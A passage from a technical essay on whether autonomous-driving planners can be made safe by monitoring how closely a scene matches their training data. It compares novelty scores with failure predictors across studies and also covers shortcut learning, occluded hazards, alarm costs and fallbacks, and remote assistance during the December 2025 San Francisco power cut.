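The novelty scores did predict errors for LaneSegNet, the other system in the audit, which draws a map of the nearby lanes from camera images. Advani and colleagues counted a map as a failure if its lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from the real ones.

| Information used | Type of monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera features, averaged over each image | Novelty score | 0.636 |
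| Camera features from the lower, road-facing part of each image | Novelty score | 0.679 |
| Bird's-eye-view features in a 2 × 2 grid | Novelty score | 0.729 |
| Bird's-eye-view features in a 2 × 2 grid | Failure predictor | 0.773 |
| Camera and bird's-eye-view features | Failure predictor | 0.780 |
| The predicted lanes | Failure predictor | 0.825 |
| The predicted lanes with camera and bird's-eye-view features | Failure predictor | 0.811 |

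With the same bird's-eye-view features, training on failures raised the AUROC only from 0.729 to 0.773, so much of the apparent advantage of failure predictors may come from better inputs rather than the failure labels. Keeping some location information also helped the novelty scores, which supports the suspicion that averaging hurt their performance on VAD.

An AUROC of 0.729 gives only a modest practical benefit. At the threshold the researchers had chosen in advance, the novelty score flagged 16% of the scenes. The average lane error was 0.66 metres in those scenes and 0.47 metres in the rest, so rejecting the flagged scenes would have reduced the average error by only about 6%. The test left out scenes in which no predicted lane could be paired with a real one, and it didn't penalise missing lanes, so it provides little evidence about the worst maps.

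Adding internal features to the best monitor did not clearly improve it for either VAD or LaneSegNet. For LaneSegNet, the AUROC changed by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Xiong and colleagues had used VAD's internal features to predict collisions. Given this result, it is unclear how much of their success a monitor could achieve using only the vehicle's speed and planned path.

The audit shows that novelty poorly predicts which ordinary scenes a planner will get wrong, but it doesn't settle whether novelty helps predict errors when a vehicle encounters a flood or a new kind of road. Supporters of trust by match care most about such cases. The audit's tests replayed recordings, so a bad plan never took the vehicle into an unfamiliar position, and the test scenes came from the same collections as the training scenes.

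### Why a high density does not mean a good match

Many novelty scores assume that familiar inputs have a high probability density and unfamiliar ones a low density. But even a generative model, which learns the distribution of its training images, can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites Nalisnick and colleagues, among others, for this finding.

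Part of the explanation is that density is not the same as probability. Suppose an image consists of 10,000 numbers, as a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels does, and each number is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The density at a distance r from the centre is proportional to

e^(−r²/2),

so it is highest at the centre, where every number is 0. But r² is the sum of 10,000 squares, each of which averages 1. It is therefore close to 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. More than 99% of all images drawn from this distribution lie between 98 and 102 units from the centre.

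The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷¹ times the density at radius 100, yet almost no images fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. If the training images look like visual noise, a uniform grey image would get the best possible density score without resembling any of them. A camera covered by mud might produce a similar image.

One could instead reject any image whose density is unusually high or low. This would catch the uniform image, but not an image in which the first number is 100 and the other 9,999 are 0. That image's distance from the centre is 100, so its density is typical, even though its first number is 100 standard deviations from the mean.

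Density also depends on how developers describe the data. Suppose the brightness x of a camera image lies between 0 and 1, with density 2x. Bright images are then more common than dark ones, and a dark image gets a low density. If the developers record x² instead, the same images are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every image then gets the same density, so the dark image no longer looks unusual even though the street is the same.

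Reconstruction errors can mislead in a similar way. In *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Chen, Yoon and Shao again compared Californian roads with an indoor track. The indoor images were much plainer, and an autoencoder trained on the road images reconstructed them more accurately than its own training images, so the unfamiliar track scored as a better match than the roads.

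### Features that the network never needed

Distances in a latent representation avoid some of these problems, because they ignore much of the detail in the pixels. But Li and colleagues argue that they have an error that no better formula can remove. A network learns the features it needs for its task and has no reason to learn others. If g(x) is the latent representation of an input x, and a familiar input and an unfamiliar one have the same representation, then any score s computed from it must also be the same:

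if g(x₁) = g(x₂), then s(g(x₁)) = s(g(x₂)).

In one demonstration, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, so the network's representations of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. A planner that learned only whether the lane ahead is clear could likewise represent a burning car at the roadside almost the same way as a parked one.

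To estimate the size of this error, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a linear classifier on their features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real monitor doesn't have this advantage, because nobody can show it the unfamiliar images in advance. Even so, the classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups on the harder collections. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible. A more flexible classifier might close part of the gap, but it couldn't separate inputs with identical features.

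Irrelevant features can also hide the ones that do differ. When the researchers kept only the directions that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis distance's detection performance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set made the distance worse at detecting others. A developer who tunes a monitor to detect snow may therefore make it less sensitive to floods.

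Li and colleagues conclude that larger models, ensembles and training on examples of unfamiliar images don't solve the underlying problem. This is compatible with the finding by Grewal and colleagues that an ensemble predicted failures well, because the two tests differ. Li and colleagues test whether a monitor can tell that an image comes from a different distribution, while Grewal and colleagues test whether it can tell that the car is about to leave the road. An ensemble could miss many unfamiliar images and still detect most of those that cause a failure.

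The argument about identical features applies more strongly to a monitor that reads only the planner's own representation. If the planner represents the burning car and the parked car identically, it will plan the same path past both, and neither a novelty score nor a failure predictor based on that representation can warn about the fire. A separately trained network could, if it has learned features that distinguish fires from parked cars.

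### When novelty can be learned at all

Whether developers can build a reliable novelty score from familiar scenes alone depends on what they assume about the unfamiliar ones.

Let P be the training distribution, Q a distribution of new scenes, and R the set of scenes that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate is then P(R), and the detection rate is Q(R). Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of scenes. Then, for every possible monitor,

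Q(R) ≤ P(R) + D.

Suppose that 70% of the scenes in a new city are just like those in the training distribution, and the other 30% are unlike any of them. D is then at most 0.3, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% can flag at most 31% of the new city's scenes, even if its developers know both distributions exactly. There is no reason to flag a scene that is just like the training data, so a driving monitor should not be judged by how well it detects that an image comes from another city.

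The bound describes the best possible monitor, but developers who know only P can't be sure of coming close to it. As with conformal anomaly detection, familiar data can't guarantee any detection rate, because the new scenes might all lie outside R.

If they know how likely each new scene is, the best score is the ratio of the two densities,

q(x)/p(x),

where p and q are the densities of P and Q. For any false-alarm rate, no other score detects more. When q is the same everywhere, this ratio is highest where p is lowest, and a density score is therefore the best choice. But this amounts to assuming that new scenes are spread evenly over whatever space the developers use to describe them. In pixel space, nearly all such scenes would look like random noise, which is not what vehicles meet on the road.

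Developers who choose a latent representation are therefore guessing which kinds of novelty will occur. They may guess well for known hazards such as rain, glare or a failing camera, but they can't test the guess on events that nobody has thought of.

### Scores that take the driving task into account

Supporters of trust by match can reply that these failures come from measuring similarity in the wrong way, and that a score should depend only on what matters for driving. LaneSegNet provides some evidence for this. Its novelty score improved from 0.636 to 0.729 when the researchers replaced averaged camera features with a coarse map of the surroundings, even though they fitted the density without failure labels.

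Chen and colleagues go further. Their monitor receives a map of the pixels that most influenced a steering network, along with ten numbers from near the network's output. It learns to predict

n(x) = |y − p(x)|,

where y is the correct steering angle and p(x) the network's answer. If the network steers 3 degrees to the left when the correct angle is 5 degrees to the left, n(x) should be 2. On the road y is unknown, and the predicted error serves as the novelty score.

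To get examples of large errors, they altered the training images slightly to mislead the steering network. In one image, a change too small to see moved the predicted steering angle from 0 to 26 degrees. The monitor trained on both the original and the altered images, while the steering network trained only on the originals.

When the unfamiliar images came from an entirely different collection of drives, the new score did about as well as the best older ones. It did better when the images looked familiar but the network made errors. It clearly separated the altered images from ordinary ones, while the autoencoders' scores for the two groups overlapped heavily. As the researchers made ordinary images brighter, the steering error and the new score both grew, but the autoencoders' scores hardly changed. The same researchers had earlier treated tolerance of brightness as an advantage of structural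 similarity, so this result also shows that a plausible idea of what matters for driving can be wrong.

The monitor detected the deliberate alterations well, but it had trained on the same kind, which made that part of the test easier. The brightness test is more convincing because brightness was not one of those alterations, although the change may have been too mild to represent real glare.

The improvement is weaker evidence for trust by match, because a score that learns to predict the steering error no longer measures how closely a scene resembles the training data. It is a failure predictor, even if its developers call it a novelty score, and it needs examples of errors. The LaneSegNet result supports trust by match better, because its density score used relevant features but still measured only resemblance.

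### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these studies combines the conditions needed to decide between the views.

| Study | The network's driving affects what happens next | Conditions beyond the training data | Novelty score tested | Predictor trained on failures tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and colleagues | Yes | Yes, weather and darkness | Yes | No |
| Grewal and colleagues | Yes | Yes, weather and darkness | Yes | No |
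| *EvoEye* | Yes | No large shift | Yes | Yes |
| Advani and colleagues | No | No large shift | Yes | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | New routes | No | Yes |

In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) answer one objection to the audit by testing failure predictors while the planners drove in CARLA. They trained a small monitor on the internal features of each of three planners, including VAD. The monitors predicted collisions and traffic violations within the next 2 seconds with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87, and 0.81 to 0.92 on 220 new routes. With the original alarm thresholds, 2.7% to 6.4% of harmless frames on those routes caused false alarms. Failure predictors can therefore transfer to new routes, but the study did not compare them with a novelty score, and new routes are a milder change than new kinds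 of event.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) is a better basis for the decisive test. It adds new obstacles, road layouts and behaviours to CARLA, and pairs each changed route with an unchanged one at the same location and with equivalent traffic. If a planner crashes only on the changed route, the change probably caused the crash, rather than a difficult junction.

Researchers could extend these pairs by testing several strengths of each change, such as five levels of rain or obstacles that look progressively less like anything in the training data. Several planners would drive every route. The monitors would score the same drives without braking, because preventing a crash would also remove the evidence of whether the warning was right. The comparison should include novelty scores based on images and on planning features, an ensemble, a failure predictor, an outside check such as RSS, and a simple monitor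 that uses only speed and the planned path.

The researchers should report the AUROC separately for each level of change, so that a novelty score can't get a high AUROC just from detecting rain. They should also measure how much each novelty score improves the best failure predictor, and test that predictor on kinds of change it wasn't trained on. If the true AUROC is 0.8 and there are many successful drives, they would need roughly 180 independent failures per level to keep the standard error near 0.02, counting all the frames before one crash as a single failure.

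If novelty scores distinguished the levels but not the failures within a level, they would be useful for slowing down in a storm but not for deciding which plans to reject. If adding them improved the failure predictor on kinds of change it had never trained on, that would be a good reason for vehicles to keep measuring their match to the training data. If the failure predictor did just as well on those changes without them, adding a novelty score would mostly cause unnecessary stops.

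## Is a familiar situation a safe one?

Trust by match also relies on the claim that a vehicle can act on a learned output when the match is good. The distance bound behind this view is e + (K₁ + K₂) · d, where d is the distance to the nearest training example, e is the network's error on that example, and K₁ and K₂ limit how quickly the network's output and the correct output change with the input. A good match only means that d is small, so the output may still be wrong. The error e may be large, or K₁ may be so large that a tiny change in the input changes the plan. And if two situations look identical to the sensors but call for different driving, no finite K₂ exists.

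### Gaps in the data and gaps in the learning

Hodge and colleagues draw the ODD as a region containing a smaller one, which the trained model covers. The rest of the ODD contains conditions for which the data were missing or wrong. The smaller region also has holes, where the developers had the data but the network learned the wrong thing or nothing.

Choosing the training settings that give the best overall score can create such a hole. If a particular traffic sign makes up 1% of the images, a detector that never recognises it can still score 99%. It may even outscore a version that recognises this sign but makes a few more mistakes on the others.

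Hodge and colleagues count both kinds of gap as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. That label seems confusing for the holes, because these inputs occur regularly in the training distribution. The unlearned sign would get a good nearest-neighbour score, since the training data contains plenty of close examples. Hodge and colleagues point out that developers can tailor a separate monitoring algorithm to detect familiar inputs that cause errors, but such a monitor is a failure predictor and needs examples of those errors.

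### Planners that rely on the car's own motion

Many weaknesses in planning come from shortcuts, which are patterns that give the right answer in the recordings for a reason that doesn't hold on the road. The best-documented shortcut involves the car's own speed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where continuing the car's current motion usually works.

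An earlier network, AD-MLP, had matched the best planners on nuScenes by using the car's motion and recent path, without any camera images. Li, Yu and colleagues removed the recent path, because a human driver had produced it, and kept only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and route command. They called this version Ego-MLP and compared it with two camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD. The last column of the table shows how often planned paths hit the edge of the road, a measure they introduced.

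| Planner | Path error | Collision rate | Road-edge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the present speed, no cameras | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, own motion and blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, cameras without own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

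Ego-MLP's score shows that a planner can do well on the test by using the shortcut, but not that camera-based planners use it. The blank-image results are better evidence that they do. With blank images, VAD's path error rose by only 9 centimetres, so it got most of its path accuracy from the car's own motion. The cameras did contribute something, since the collision and road-edge rates rose by about 64% and 50%.

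Li, Yu and colleagues also changed the speed given to VAD. Halving it raised the path error to 3.19 metres. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because any good planner would plan a shorter path for a slower car.

A planner may rely on the vehicle's speed as much on an ordinary street as it does when given a blank image. A novelty score wouldn't reject the street, though it would probably reject the blank image. This is why *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) concludes that a low error on recorded drives is weak evidence that a planner reasons over the scene.

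### Copying the driver's last action

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists a related shortcut, in which a learned planner copies the expert driver's previous action. If the driver does something new at only 100 of 10,000 recorded moments, a planner that always repeats the last action is right 99% of the time. It is wrong whenever the driver starts to brake, starts moving or begins a turn.

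This problem is more serious than it appears in recorded drives. In a recording, once the human driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, the falling speed becomes part of the planner's next input, so the planner can correctly continue braking without using the camera. On the road, the planner has to start braking itself. Its input also reflects its own previous action, so a car that has stopped may stay stopped.

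Developers could train this planner and one that brakes because of the pedestrian on the same recordings, then use the same novelty score based on camera images for both. On a familiar street, the score would be equally low for both, because it depends on the current image and the training images, not on what either planner learned from them. A close match to the training data therefore doesn't show whether a planner learned to respond to the pedestrian or to rely on a shortcut. Advani and colleagues make a similar point about latent representations, in which the features that matter for failure may be common in the training data. That could help explain why novelty scores did so badly on VAD.

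### Attempts to remove the shortcut

Developers have tried to remove the shortcut by changing the planner's design. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) attribute the shortcut to mixing the car's motion into the planner's picture of the surroundings at an early stage. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that builds this picture without the car's motion and another that uses the motion, and a later module combines the two. On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD had a path error of 0.47 metres and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28% for the team's own rerun of VAD.

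When Tang and colleagues set the speed input to zero, AdaptiveAD's error rose to 4.08 metres and VAD's to 5.54. Both errors grew roughly ninefold, so most of the difference comes from AdaptiveAD's lower original error, although the paper presents it as much greater resilience. The result on Bench2Drive, a set of routes in the CARLA simulator, is more convincing. With the speed input at zero, AdaptiveAD kept 30% of its original success rate and VAD kept 20%. The new design seems to reduce the dependence without removing it, and *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge.

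Better tests don't automatically expose shortcuts either. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark built from recorded drives, leaves out scenes that a car could handle at constant velocity and scores each plan in a four-second simulation. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera images used by a planner called DrivoR with stored views from earlier drives past the same place. These views could show a crossing or a bend but none of the current traffic. All three versions in the table also received data on the car's own motion.

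| Information about the surroundings | NAVSIM score (out of 100) | Bench2Drive routes completed without infractions |
|---|---|---|
| Live camera images | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Stored views from earlier drives | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| None | 72.9 | 2.4% |

A planner with no information about the traffic around it thus came within 3 points of the same planner with cameras. Löwens and colleagues found that in scenes where it stopped for a crossing or a red light, the car had usually already started braking in the recording. The planner without live images did far worse in Bench2Drive, where drives are much longer than four seconds and every route begins at a standstill, so the initial speed doesn't indicate what the car should do next.

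DrivoR scored slightly better on Pittsburgh scenes when it was trained without data from Pittsburgh, so memorised streets are unlikely to explain the high score. The high score came from the road layout and the car's own motion, both of which are present whenever a normal vehicle drives on a familiar street.

### An obstacle that the network represents but doesn't avoid

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested whether a planner uses the information it has about an obstacle. They ran Alpamayo-1.5, one of NVIDIA's reasoning models, on pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle from the model's latent representation with an AUROC of 0.998, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it.

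Some of those collisions were unavoidable, because at 8 metres the car sometimes had no room to stop. To find out how many, the researchers gave the obstacle's exact position and size to a routine that steered each path towards a stop as the model generated it. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%, and all the remaining collisions were at 8 metres. The model could therefore produce a braking path in most cases where one was needed.

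The failure also appeared when the model drove continuously through reconstructions of real drives. In 24 scenes, the car ahead stopped and the model had to brake. Without the added steering, the model hit the car in 13 of them, and with it, in none. All the hazards were synthetic, so these figures aren't crash rates for a real vehicle.

Whether these situations count as familiar is debatable. Stopped cars are common in recordings, so a score based on the objects in view would presumably indicate a good match. But Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of nuScenes frames in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, because human drivers normally react earlier. A score that combined speed with distance might therefore indicate a poor match, but developers would have to know in advance that this combination matters.

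A failure predictor has an advantage here because the planner's latent representation already contains evidence of danger. Cercola and colleagues trained small networks to estimate from that representation whether an obstacle was present and how far away it was. Using these estimates instead of the obstacle's exact position, the steering routine cut the share of colliding paths at new simulated sites from 65.0% to 11.7%. But the obstacle detector stopped working on images from the other simulator, so this safeguard also needed images similar to its training data.

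### When the sensors can't tell two situations apart

Even a planner without shortcuts can't act on information it doesn't have. Suppose a vehicle approaches a delivery van parked at the kerb. In situation s₁ nobody is behind the van, and in situation s₂ a pedestrian behind it is about to step out. The van blocks the view, so the sensors record the same observation x in both.

Let n be any novelty score computed from the observation, and f the planner. If O(s) is the observation that situation s produces, then

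O(s₁) = O(s₂) = x, so n(O(s₁)) = n(O(s₂)) = n(x).

The plan f(x) is also the same in both situations. If the vehicle should hold a steady 40 kilometres per hour in s₁ and slow down in s₂, f(x) is wrong in at least one of them. A threshold on n can't correct this, because the monitor either accepts the plan in both situations or rejects it in both. This is true however good the score is and however much data its developers have.

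The same holds for a failure predictor that uses only x. At best it can learn how often people step out from behind vans like this one. Suppose this happens once in every 10,000 drives past such a van, and the training data include 5,000 of these drives. Then there is about a 61% chance that nobody steps out in any of the recordings. In that case, the scene would closely match the training data, and the recorded driving would look flawless because all 5,000 drivers passed safely.

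A separately trained network can't help here because the difference never reached the sensors, unlike with the burning car that a planner represents as a parked one. The vehicle can choose a speed that is safe in both situations, for example by following a worst-case rule such as RSS, though it loses time when nobody is there. It could also get more information from another viewpoint or from memory.

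Memory helps if the pedestrian was visible earlier. If she walked behind the van three seconds ago, the images from those seconds differ between s₁ and s₂, and software that keeps them can tell the two apart. The proof then applies to whole histories instead of single observations. If she was already behind the van when the van came into view, memory doesn't help, because the histories are identical too.

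Comparing histories also makes close matches rarer. If each moment belongs to one of 100 types, there are up to a million possible sequences of three moments, and most of them may never occur in the recordings. A monitor that compares whole sequences might therefore raise many more false alarms.

A longer memory can also strengthen the copying shortcut, because the history includes the car's own recent motion. Cercola and colleagues found that, in clips NVIDIA had flagged as unusual events, removing the car's motion history shifted Alpamayo-1.5's plan along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did.

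Stored views from earlier drives are another form of memory. Löwens and colleagues found that their planner drove more cautiously where heavy traffic was likely. A vehicle could use such memory to slow down on a street where people often cross between parked vans, but not to tell whether anyone is behind a particular van.

### Inputs that someone has altered on purpose

In the hidden-pedestrian case, the same observation requires two different actions. The opposite problem occurs when a network responds differently to two nearly identical observations that require the same action. An attacker can exploit this by making small changes to an input that alter the network's output but barely affect a similarity measure, as with the altered images that Chen and colleagues used to test their steering monitor.

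This means K₁ in the distance bound is very large in some directions. Networks may behave smoothly under the changes that weather and traffic usually produce, but an attacker can look for changes under which they don't. A low novelty score is therefore poor evidence of safety if someone may have tampered with the input. A check that uses a different sensor may help, since the same change might not affect both sensors.

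### Combining the match with tests on familiar cases

Defenders of trust by match can accept all of this and reply that they meant a good match only as a necessary condition. Developers should first test the planner thoroughly on familiar situations to find the gaps in its learning. On the road, the novelty score then checks whether those test results apply. Without that check, a vehicle might rely on excellent test results during a flood, even though none of the tests included one.

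This reply divides the risk into two parts:

risk = (share of accepted familiar cases × their failure rate) + (share of missed unfamiliar cases × their failure rate).

Suppose that 99% of situations are familiar and the monitor accepts all of them, and that the planner fails in one in a million of these. The other 1% are unfamiliar, and the planner fails in one in a thousand of those. If the monitor catches nine tenths of the unfamiliar cases, it misses 0.1% of all situations. The risk is then

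0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00000199,

or about two failures per million situations, half from each part. This leaves out any harm from the fallback itself.

Without the monitor, the risk in this example would be about 11 per million, so the novelty score is clearly worth having. But a perfect monitor would reduce the risk only from about two per million to one. If a shortcut raised the failure rate in familiar cases to one in 100,000, the total risk would be about 11 per million even with the original monitor, and perfecting the monitor would remove less than a tenth of it.

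The defence therefore depends on showing that failures in familiar situations really are that rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n such tests, the failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%, which is a thousand times the one-in-a-million rate assumed above. To support a claim of one in a million, developers would need about three million independent tests without a failure.

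Independence is hard to achieve, since 3,000 frames from a single drive might contain only a few separate situations. The tests must also be drawn at random from the familiar situations the vehicle will meet, so the limit doesn't cover inputs an attacker has chosen.

The failure rate can also be high in the situations where a shortcut matters, even if the limit on the average is low. Li, Yu and colleagues report that turns make up 13% of the nuScenes evaluation data. In 3,000 tests with that mix, 390 would involve turns, and the limit for turns alone would be about 0.8%. If only three tests required the car to start braking for a stationary obstacle, three successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% in such cases.

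Developers can fill this gap with designed tests that vary the obstacle separately from the car's speed, such as matched scenes with and without an obstacle. A planner that copies its last action would fail many of these tests, even if it did well on ordinary recordings. But the developers choose the obstacles and distances, so the failure rate in these tests isn't the failure rate on the road. To estimate the rate on the road, they would still need a large random sample of familiar driving.

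## Can a vehicle act well on a warning that the match is poor?

The estimate of two failures per million situations left out any harm from the fallback, the action a vehicle takes when it rejects a plan. The vehicle has to take this action among other road users, usually without knowing whether the alarm is real. A novelty score reduces risk only if the fallback is safer on average than the plan it replaces. This is not easy to arrange, because a harmless form of caution is not always available.

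### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitor checks the match once a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of familiar moments, or about 36 times an hour. Suppose also that a dangerous mismatch occurs once in 100 hours and the monitor catches it 95% of the time. In 100 hours, the monitor raises about 3,600 false alarms and an average of 0.95 real ones, so about 1 alarm in 3,800 is real.

Whether the vehicle should respond to such an alarm depends on what the response costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, B the harm the response prevents if it is, and C the harm the response causes if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile if

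p · B > (1 − p) · C.

With p = 1/3,800, responding to a real danger has to prevent about 3,800 times as much harm as a needless response causes. Easing off the accelerator for a second could meet this condition, because it does almost no harm. An emergency stop in fast traffic probably couldn't. If one needless stop in 1,000 led to a rear-end collision, the vehicle would cause about four collisions for every real danger it detected. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 checks to about 1 in 380,000.

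### Pooling evidence over time

One remedy is for the vehicle to respond only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the vehicle would respond needlessly about once in 280 hours. But waiting for three alarms delays the response by two seconds after the first alarm and makes short dangers easier to miss. If a danger lasts for only three checks, and each check independently has a 95% chance of detecting it, the chance that all three detect it is 0.95³, or about 86%.

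But false alarms tend to come in bursts. Suppose half of all false alarms are followed by another a second later. The 36 false alarms then arrive in about 18 bursts, and a quarter of these last at least three checks. This leaves 4.5 needless responses an hour, so pooling cuts them by a factor of 8 instead of 10,000. About 1 response in 525 is now to a real danger.

A running total is less affected by a missed detection than the three-in-a-row rule. Each check adds the logarithm of how many times more likely its result is in a dangerous mismatch than in a familiar moment. With the same figures, an alarm adds ln(0.95/0.01) ≈ 4.6 and a quiet check subtracts about 3.0, but the total never falls below zero. If the vehicle responds when the total reaches 13, three alarms in a row are enough. If a quiet check follows the second alarm, the total drops from 9.1 to 6.1 and two more alarms are enough,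 whereas the three-in-a-row rule would need three more. Statisticians call this a CUSUM test. Like the martingale in conformal anomaly detection, it overcounts the evidence from nearly identical frames.

### The time left to respond

If a vehicle travels at speed v, takes a time t to respond and then brakes at b, it needs a distance of

v·t + v²/(2b)

to stop. At 15 m/s (54 kilometres per hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², this comes to 7.5 + 18.75 metres, or about 26 metres. Every further second of deliberation adds 15 metres. If an obstacle is 26.25 metres away and the vehicle deliberates for one second too long, only 3.75 metres remain for braking, and it hits the obstacle at 13.4 m/s.

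Waiting for three alarms in a row takes two seconds and raises the total distance to about 56 metres. The vehicle can shorten this by braking gently from the first alarm. At 2 m/s², it slows from 15 to 11 m/s in those two seconds while covering 26 metres. A full stop from there takes another 15.6 metres, for a total of about 42 metres. If the second and third alarms never come, the passengers lose only a little time.

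The novelty score doesn't indicate whether there is a danger or how far away it is. A vehicle can wait for more evidence if it has 200 metres to spare but not if it has 20, yet a score for the whole scene may be the same in both cases.

### What the vehicle can do instead

The mildest response is to slow down as the mismatch score rises, as the Navlab did. Suppose the score s runs from 0 to 1 and the vehicle drives at (1 − s) times its normal speed. At s = 0.3, a normal speed of 15 m/s drops to 10.5 m/s, and the stopping distance falls from 26 metres to about 14. A vehicle can also choose a more cautious learned plan, for instance with the worst-case rule of Robust Imitative Planning, or hand over to a simpler planner, as Richter and Roy's robot or a Simplex system does.

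| Response | What it assumes | What perception must still get right |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed as the score rises | Risk rises with the score, and slow driving is safe here | Obstacles in the path |
| More cautious learned plan | At least one model or candidate path is still sound | The road, other road users and their movements |
| Simpler planner | A fixed rule is safe in this place | Free space and nearby obstacles |
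| Remote assistance | The vehicle can wait, the connection works and a person is free | Enough to wait safely and to reject bad advice |
| Stop in the lane | A stationary vehicle is safe there | Very little, apart from traffic behind |
| Pull over and stop | There is a safe place within reach | The vehicle's own position, free space, and anyone near or under the vehicle |

A poor match gives reason to doubt perception as well as planning, and stopping in the lane is the only response that comes close to working without perception. If the perception component misses a pedestrian, a slower vehicle still hits her, though at a lower speed, and a simpler planner that uses the same list of objects doesn't avoid her. Pulling over is a complete driving manoeuvre, so it also needs an accurate picture of the scene.

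### How operators describe their requests for help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators how they use remote assistance. Aurora (2026) replied that its driverless lorries request help "in certain scenarios", such as an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway. According to Motional's letter, its vehicles make a controlled stop in an "ambiguous or novel situation" and propose a plan for a person to approve or change. Nuro's letter mentions "uncertainty or unusual situations", and May Mobility's mentions plans that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's vehicles request help when a situation is ambiguous, even if they could proceed with confidence.

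These companies describe when a vehicle asks for help, but none mentions a score for how well the situation matches the training data, defines "ambiguous" or "novel", or gives a threshold. The letters are therefore no evidence that vehicles on the road use trust by match. They don't rule it out either, because several of the companies withhold technical details as trade secrets.

After a request, a remote worker at most of these companies can only give advice, which the vehicle may reject. According to Tesla's letter, its operators may also take direct control as a last resort once the vehicle has slowed to 2 miles per hour or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. All the companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office questions this, citing a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle.

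Remote advice comes too late for most emergencies. *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The signal's round trip alone takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, during which a vehicle at 15 m/s travels 4.5 to 7.5 metres. Getting an answer takes seconds, and Waymo acknowledges that the requests aren't meant for avoiding collisions.

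The number of remote agents also limits how often vehicles can ask for help. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drive over four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, about 1,200 vehicles are moving at any moment. If each raised 36 false alarms an hour and sent them all to agents, each agent would receive a request about every 6 seconds. Waymo's actual requests must be much rarer or mostly need no answer. The company reports that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies.

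### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, a check the company introduced "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was smaller. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, so some vehicles waited too long and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its vehicles to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

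City officials described the effects at a hearing in March 2026. Their dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that police officers had to help clear Waymo vehicles from at least four junctions. Waymo told a state regulator that stalled vehicles had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company did not say how many vehicles had stalled.

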